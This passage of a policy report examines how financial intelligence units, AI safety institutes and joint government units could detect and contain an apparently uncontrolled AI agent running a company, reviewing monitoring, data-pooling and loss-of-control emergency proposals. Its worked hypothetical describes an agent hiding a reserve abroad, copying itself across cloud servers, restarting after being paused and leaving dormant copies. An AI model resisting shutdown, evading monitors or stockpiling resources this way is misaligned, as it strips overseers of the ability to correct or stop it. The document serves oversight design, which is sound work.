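Aviation provides some evidence for the objection, since people do seem to tell more to a body that cannot punish them. In 1975 the American aviation regulator set up a scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes, but many pilots feared that the regulator would punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes names before sharing them.

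The reply is that bank reports are mostly about a developer's customers. A developer would usually want to know that a customer was an agent with nobody in charge, since the agent might be breaking the developer's terms or about to run up a bill. Developers who cooperate also get free testing by experts who find faults before criminals do. A government that fears losing voluntary access can make access compulsory, as the EU has done.

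The objection is stronger for an institute without legal powers than for a regulator, which developers already expect to investigate them, and stronger for investigation than for advice. An institute could protect itself by keeping the bank files in a team that does not test models, but developers would have to trust that separation, and the same director would run both teams. A country with a good voluntary institute and no AI regulator would be taking a real risk by giving the institute this mandate, and should start with a smaller one.

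### Writing indicators and advising on cases

In the smaller role, the financial intelligence unit (FIU) still receives the reports. The institute helps write the list of warning signs that banks look for and answers questions about the few cases that analysts cannot settle.

A precedent from American export controls shows that technical specialists can improve bank reporting without running the reporting system. In 2022 and 2023 FinCEN issued joint alerts with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency in the Commerce Department. The bureau knew which electronic parts Russia needed for its weapons and how buyers disguised the orders. FinCEN, which knew how to explain this to banks, asked them to put a code phrase in their reports. The comparison with AI is incomplete because evading export controls is a crime, and the bureau has agents who can investigate it.

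An AI institute could tell banks things that are hard to learn from payments alone. It could explain how a bill for using a developer's model differs from a bill for renting processors, or what an AI agent would probably buy first after losing an account. It would also know when a new model had made an old warning sign useless.

An AI safety institute could also produce test data, which financial intelligence units lack because nobody has confirmed a real case of an uncontrolled AI agent. The institute could set up a few small companies, let AI agents run them, and give analysts the bank statements mixed with those of ordinary start-ups. Andon Labs has already run fifteen businesses in a similar way. Staged agents might spend differently from uncontrolled ones, but analysts who could not identify the staged agents should not be relied on to find uncontrolled ones.

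Advice on cases needs little personal data, because the FIU can remove the names and send only the amounts, the types of supplier and the director's answers. The work would also be limited. If one in a hundred of the roughly 10,000 alerts in the earlier hypothetical screen was still unexplained after the bank and the FIU had reviewed it, there would be a hundred cases. At 20 hours each, they would take one specialist a little over a year. An institute the size of Britain's could easily spare one specialist, but losing a good engineer to this work would have a noticeable effect on the smaller American centre.

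Bollinger and colleagues suggest a related role for safety institutes, which would connect an independent monitor with data that outsiders cannot get. They rate self-copying by an agent across cloud servers as hard to detect from outside but highly feasible with a regulator's access. This is a reason to give the advisory work to a body with some legal powers where one exists.

Analysts who don't understand AI may defer to the institute's advice, and a cautious "this could be an autonomous agent" might become the main reason for investigating a founder. The institute should have to answer the narrower question of whether the file contains any evidence that a person could stop the agent, and state its confidence in the answer.

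### The company under each arrangement

Suppose country A gives its AI institute the full mandate, with a gateway, a few investigators and a judge who can freeze accounts. The institute receives the bank's report through the FIU. An engineer asks for the itemised computing bills and finds that half the money goes to access to a developer's model and half to renting processors. The developer confirms that no person has logged in for months and offers to suspend the account.

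Before accepting, the engineer would want to know what is running on the rented processors. If it is a downloaded model that can take over the work, suspending the first account would only warn the agent. The provider in country B knows what is running, but the institute has no power to make it answer. About ten other countries have institutes similar to Britain's, which compare testing methods but, unlike the Egmont Group's members, have no agreed rules for exchanging case files. Country B's institute could ask the provider for the information, but the provider could refuse. Nobody in the institutes' network would have a reason to know about the reserve in country C.

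Under the advisory arrangement, the FIU keeps the file and sends the institute a version without names. The institute suggests that the bank use an ordinary customer review to ask who receives the cloud provider's security alerts and whether that person could pause the software for an hour on Tuesday. If the director logs in and pauses it, the bank can close the matter, and no customer has lost more than an hour of service. If he can't, the FIU has much better evidence than before, but the file stays with the FIU unless country A has also changed the law on where the FIU may send it.

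## Creating a new body or a joint unit

In country A, the FIU holds the bank's report on the AI-run company, the AI institute can interpret it, and the police or a security service could act on it. No single agency can do all three. The government could create a new organisation, or it could bring staff from the existing agencies into a joint unit without changing any agency's powers.

### An independent international monitor

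Bollinger and colleagues propose a federated international body that would continuously track what capable AI agents are doing and warn when agents depart from what their operators authorised. Governments, AI safety institutes, universities, charities and individual researchers would all contribute findings. The body would draw mostly on open sources such as company filings, code repositories and developer forums. It would also watch for unusual financial and market activity.

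Under the proposal, the monitor would be separate from several kinds of existing institution. It would not respond to incidents, because watching for slow changes and managing a crisis need different organisations, and a body that tried to do both might do neither well. It would not belong to a national-security service, because those services mostly look at foreign adversaries and would miss AI systems at work in domestic companies. It would not be a regulator, because most regulation deals with harms that lawmakers can foresee. It would also take no money from AI developers, since it would be watching their products.

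AI safety institutes would link the monitor to developers, since their existing access gives them the best chance of obtaining data that outsiders can't get. But developers grant that access voluntarily, and the monitor couldn't compel anyone to share data either. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge this and think cloud companies are unlikely to share their records voluntarily. They also expect the monitor to attract spies, and perhaps AI systems that treat it as a threat.

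They estimate it would cost about $50 million over its first two or three years, about twice the yearly budget of the American AI testing centre. Most of the money would come from philanthropic foundations, with a limit on the share from any one donor or region. They say work could start now without new laws, although their timetable lists the full body as a longer-term goal.

The case for independence is good, but separating the monitor from incident response has a drawback. If the monitor worked out that nobody controlled the company in country A, it could publish a warning, but no agency would have a duty to act on it.

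### Whether the monitor could read bank reports

The monitor that Bollinger and colleagues propose could not lawfully receive confidential bank reports. FIUs may send their files only to authorities named in law, and a foundation-funded body with contributors in many countries is not one of them. Country A's parliament could add it to the list, but files on law-abiding firms would then go to people the country had not vetted and its courts might be unable to reach.

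A treaty could solve this problem. Europol, the EU's police agency, handles financial intelligence lawfully because EU law gives it a mandate, data protection rules and an outside supervisor. But a treaty for an AI body would take years to negotiate, and the governments that signed it would control the body. It would lose much of the openness and independence that are the main reasons for having the monitor.

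Bollinger and colleagues also suggest that cloud and AI companies could share warning signs voluntarily, as financial firms do through fraud consortia. For example, members of Cifas, a British non-profit founded in 1988, record customers who they believe have committed fraud, and other members check those records before opening an account. This shows that a private body can lawfully handle sensitive financial information. But Cifas members can record a customer only if they have enough evidence of fraud to go to the police, and the company has not defrauded anyone.

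Information could flow more easily in the other direction, from the monitor to the police, FIUs and banks. Anyone can send a tip to the police or an FIU. The Swiss reports on terrorist financing suggest that banks respond well when somebody else has named a suspect. If the monitor published the wallet address or cloud account of a suspected uncontrolled agent, banks and exchanges could search for it the same day. In return, FIUs could publish how many reports they had received about companies that nobody seemed to control, without naming the companies.

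### Pooling transactions without names

Arnold proposes a different kind of institution, a "National Security Data Enclave". It would be a secure computer environment where banks pool records of cross-border payments, with codes replacing customers' names. The banks could use the pool only to train AI models that detect proliferation financing, and the law would protect them from the usual privacy claims. Arnold's reason is that a bank in Singapore cannot train its detection model on a London bank's transactions, even though the networks that evade sanctions operate in both places.

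Some evidence suggests that AI models trained on payment networks work better than fixed rules. Arnold cites Project Hertha, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, in which AI models did 26 per cent better at identifying criminal behaviour they had not seen before. However, those models learned from simulated crime, and the experiment did not require them to recognise a firm that behaves lawfully.

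If banks in all three countries took part, an enclave would combine records that no single bank has of the company's income in country A, its payments to the provider in country B and its transfers to the exchange in country C. A model would still need examples to learn from. Companies staged by an AI institute could supply some, but a model trained on those might only learn to recognise the institute's own experiments.

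The Netherlands has already tried pooling. In 2020, five Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to jointly search their business customers' payments, also with codes in place of names. They decided to wind it down in 2024 because the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation restricts such sharing largely to higher-risk customers. Arnold's legal exemption would therefore be essential in Europe, but it would be harder to justify for AI risk than for money laundering, which the banks see every day. An enclave would also be prone to mission creep, because it would hold millions of ordinary payments and a legislature could open it to other uses by amending one clause.

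Arnold also recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for payments that software initiates. If a chain of transfers passed through ten countries in ten seconds, for example, the system would freeze it until a person reviewed it. The company in country A makes a few large payments a month at an ordinary pace, so it would never trigger one.

### Who detects and who decides in an emergency

Several groups have published plans for a loss-of-control emergency since 2025. In most of these plans, a developer notices the problem and a senior part of government decides what to do.

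*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, finds that detection now depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. It also finds that there is no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on criteria for detection, that developers write procedures for escalating a case, and that governments consider making reporting compulsory. The British government commissioned this work, according to the House of Lords Library.

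The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would give the government a larger role. Under its September 2025 report, which Gevao summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, companies would have to report serious incidents, and in a crisis the government could demand information, direct what companies do and restrict access to models. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) has a stricter trigger for reporting. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to explain why the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of the claims in that explanation would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate containment.

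Neither plan would bring the company to anyone's attention, because its agent may run on a downloaded model that no developer can see. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, come closer to its situation. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They distinguish three degrees of severity:

- "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain
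- "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult to contain
- "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction

They also describe a "suspended" state, in which a system has what it needs to cause a loss of control but has not done so yet. Their example is a system accumulating resources. They warn that people may not know whether they are in this state, or what is preventing the harm. The company might be an early case, or a software firm that never harms anyone. Stix and colleagues call for close monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but their closing recommendations do not name an agency to run either. They also do not say which minor incidents warn of worse ones, which is what someone reading the company's file would most need to know.

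*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers the response to incidents, not their detection or verification. It argues that when control is lost by accident, for example because many agents interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers should stop them. When an AI system is deliberately resisting control, governments should escalate in steps, with authorisation at the national security level. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times for RAND, that also placed the response at the top of government. Players formed a simulated Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president.

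These arrangements suit an accident at an AI laboratory or an attack on a power grid, but no cabinet committee would meet about a firm with sales of $40,000 a month. The plans lack an official who can take weak evidence from outside the developer, have it checked, and decide whether to escalate it.

The United Kingdom, for example, takes the subject seriously but still lacks such a person. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness across government for loss of control. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work, but mentions no coordinating mechanism. Another minister's answer, also published by Parallel Parliament, confirms that the science department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. That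 department also has a Central AI Risk Function, which works with the institute to coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks. Neither answer identifies anyone who would take a case like the company's.

### What earlier bodies took to build and what they achieved

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority shows how long a new body can take to start work. The European Commission proposed it in July 2021, lawmakers adopted the regulation in 2024, and the authority opened in Frankfurt in July 2025. It will begin its main job, directly supervising about 40 high-risk financial firms, in 2028. The Commission first expected it to need about 250 staff and roughly €45 million a year, but the plan is now for more than 400 staff. At the same pace, an AI body proposed in early 2027 would open in 2031 and be fully operational in 2033.

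A European joint unit for AI risk could usefully copy part of the authority's design, though. The delegates that national FIUs send to the authority can analyse a cross-border case together, while each FIU decides what data to contribute.

Governments can set up a joint unit much faster when the agencies involved already have the powers they need. President George W. Bush announced a joint centre for terrorism intelligence in January 2003, and it opened that May. It became the National Counterterrorism Center in August 2004, and Congress wrote it into law four months later. More than 1,000 people have worked there, many on loan from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. Its budget is secret. Its analysts can search many agencies' data from one desk, and they maintain the government's central database of known and suspected terrorists.

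Putting the data in one place did not ensure that anyone followed it up. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker warned the American embassy in Abuja that his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. Other reports suggested that al-Qaeda's branch there was preparing a Nigerian for an attack. The centre had access to both the warning and the reports, but nobody connected them. On 25 December Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but his bomb failed. A White House review found that no part of the system had taken responsibility for pursuing the threat. In 2010 the centre created teams whose only job was to follow up weak leads. A unit for AI risk would need such a team from the start, because nearly all its leads would be weak.

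American states and cities also set up about 80 joint intelligence units, known as fusion centers, after 2001. A Senate subcommittee assessed them harshly in October 2012. The Department of Homeland Security could say only that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on them since 2003. Investigators reviewed 610 reports that the centers had drafted for the department over 13 months. The department never published nearly a third of them, in some cases because they lacked useful information or might have violated people's rights. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist plot. Police groups replied that it had looked only at what the centers sent to Washington and had ignored their help to local investigators. The complaint is fair, but such a wide range in the spending estimate is hard to excuse.

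The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce is a more encouraging model. It began as a one-year pilot in February 2015 and became permanent in 2016. Police give suspects' names to vetted staff from the big banks, who search their own records and report what they find. The National Crime Agency credits it with helping more than 950 investigations, which led to over 280 arrests and the seizure or restraint of about £86 million. The taskforce could start quickly because a 2013 law already let banks share information with the agency, and the banks supply their own staff. But every case starts with a suspected crime, and the agency's figures do not show how many of the arrests would have happened anyway.

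These precedents favour a joint unit over a new authority, at least for the next few years. They also suggest that the unit should be small and work on particular cases.

### How a joint unit would work

Suppose country A passes a law that creates a joint unit for uncontrolled AI systems. The law lets banks report a company that nobody seems to control, and protects them when they do. The FIU may pass these reports only to the joint unit. The time limits below are illustrative.

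| Step | Who does it | What they do | Working days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and screen | FIU analysts | Look for ordinary crime, check company and tax records, and close the obvious false alarms | 5 |
| Interpret | AI specialists and an investigator | Read the computing bills, speak to the director and test whether he can stop the agent | 10 |
| Decide | One named official | Close the case, keep watching or refer it, with written reasons | 2 |
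| Act | Police, a regulator or a security service | Use their own powers, with a judge's approval for any freeze or shutdown | Set case by case |

Screening should stay with the FIU, because its analysts know how to recognise fraud and already have the databases. They should also keep reporting to the FIU's head, given the Egmont Group's rules on independence. The AI specialists would therefore work at the FIU's offices on loan, rather than the analysts moving to theirs.

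The emergency plans are least clear about who should decide in a case this small. One official should decide, with a deputy to cover absences. A government would naturally choose a committee of agency heads, since every agency would get a seat, but each member could assume that another was dealing with the problem. Where there is an AI regulator, its head would be suitable, because that person already answers for decisions about AI and companies can challenge those decisions in court. A minister would be more accountable to voters but could be tempted to use the unit against a political opponent's business.

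The unit need not be expensive. If software cut the first review of each alert to 20 minutes, a dozen people could probably handle a year's alerts from the earlier hypothetical screen, including the hundred or so that needed a specialist. At FinCEN's average spending per post, they would cost $2.9 million a year. Staff numbers would have to rise quickly if the screen proved less accurate than the example assumes.

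Some governments might prefer to put the unit inside a police agency. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a proposal for an AI Crime Taskforce in the National Crime Agency, which also houses the UK's FIU. Such a taskforce would have investigators and technical staff close to the bank reports. But it would also have to help victims of AI-enabled fraud and abuse, and would rightly put them ahead of investigating a company with no victims.

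An existing international body could take on part of the work abroad. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, points out that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, has crisis arrangements it could extend to shocks caused by AI. Institutions can activate such arrangements without a new treaty. They would help if many AI agents caused a market panic, but the board does not investigate individual companies.

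### Where a joint unit could fail

Each agency might think that another is responsible for a case. An FIU analyst who finds no crime has normally finished the job, and an AI specialist who finds an unusual agent may expect the police to deal with it. To prevent this, the named official should be responsible for every open case from the day it leaves the FIU. Someone outside the unit should also check each year whether any case has gone months without a decision. These steps would show who made each decision, though they wouldn't improve the decisions themselves.

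The first three steps take 17 working days in total, during which the company would spend about $27,000 on computing. Most cases can wait that long, but if there are signs that the agent is copying itself, the specialists should be able to take the case to the official the same day. A case should also go to the official automatically when a deadline is missed, so that an overworked analyst cannot hold it up for months. The drawback is that the official would sometimes have an incomplete file, and should then normally ask for more evidence before approving any action.

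Access rules are a more serious weakness. Each agency in the unit obtains data under its own law, and some laws allow more than others. People who work side by side therefore have a practical reason to send each request through the colleague with the fewest restrictions. The rules can also loosen over time. Until March 2012, the National Counterterrorism Center generally had 180 days to search other agencies' databases for links to terrorism before it had to delete information about Americans with no such link. New guidelines that month extended the limit to as much as five years. Officials argued that a record can turn out to matter long after an agency collects it, an argument that applies to nearly all records.

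To prevent this, the law could require every record to keep the restrictions of the agency that supplied it. A bank report would stay under the FIU's rules even when an intelligence officer in the unit opened it, and the officer could not copy it into the security service's system. Software can enforce these restrictions and log each search, but it can't stop staff from sharing information in conversation. The unit should therefore also remove names from files wherever the specialists don't need them. These measures would slow the work and sometimes hide a connection that a freer search would have found, but those drawbacks are reasonable to accept because the unit would mostly examine lawful companies.

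The last danger is that the unit would have too little to do. Many fusion centers widened their work from terrorism to all crimes and hazards, partly because most saw very little terrorism. The National Counterterrorism Center added drug cartels to its work in 2025, after the Trump administration designated several as terrorist organisations. A unit for AI risk could go three years without a confirmed case, which would tempt its managers to look into automated trading, deepfakes or unpopular AI companies to protect their budget.

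One reply is to avoid creating permanent jobs. Except for a small core, the staff could stay with their own agencies and meet once a week. The three-year expiry suggested earlier for an AI remit could apply to the unit's powers too. Part-time staff might lose interest or practice, so the AI institute should regularly send them invented cases, including some that look alarming and turn out to be harmless. The legislature could then judge the unit by the share of these cases it got right instead of by the number of investigations. But a unit can do well on tests its own colleagues designed and still miss a real agent, so good results would not prove it was worth keeping.

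### The company's file in a joint unit

The bank in country A reports the company, and an FIU analyst again finds no crime to pursue. The new law allows her to pass the file to the AI specialists, and she does so on the fourth day.

A specialist reads the itemised computing bills, and an investigator visits the director and asks him to pause the software for an hour. The director finds the password and pauses it, but twenty minutes later the company's e-mails start going out again. The investigator thinks the agent has resisted being switched off. The specialist is less sure, because engineers often set cloud software to restart automatically after a fault. She asks the director to turn that setting off and try again. If the software stays off this time, the director has been careless but can stop his agent, and the official closes the case.

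Suppose instead that the software starts again from an account the director has never seen. The official now has good reason to refer the case, but must be careful about the order of events. Freezing the bank account would be easiest, since a judge in country A can order it under the new law, but it would also warn the agent, which could still draw on its reserve in country C. It would be better to wait until the provider in country B has agreed to suspend both accounts, and then do everything on the same day.

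Whether that works depends on agencies the joint unit does not control. A call from country B's own regulator or security service would make the provider more likely to cooperate. If country B has a similar unit, the two units could arrange the call within days. If not, country A's official has to find an agency there that is willing and legally able to help. Country C's exchange might freeze the reserve voluntarily, but country C's FIU still cannot order a freeze unless it suspects a crime.

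The unit would also have to decide when to end the freeze. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat lets the original problem return, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies of itself. The specialists would need to examine what was running on the rented machines before the official released the company's money. If they found a copy of the agent's software but not the keys to the reserve in country C, they could not rule out that another copy held the keys.
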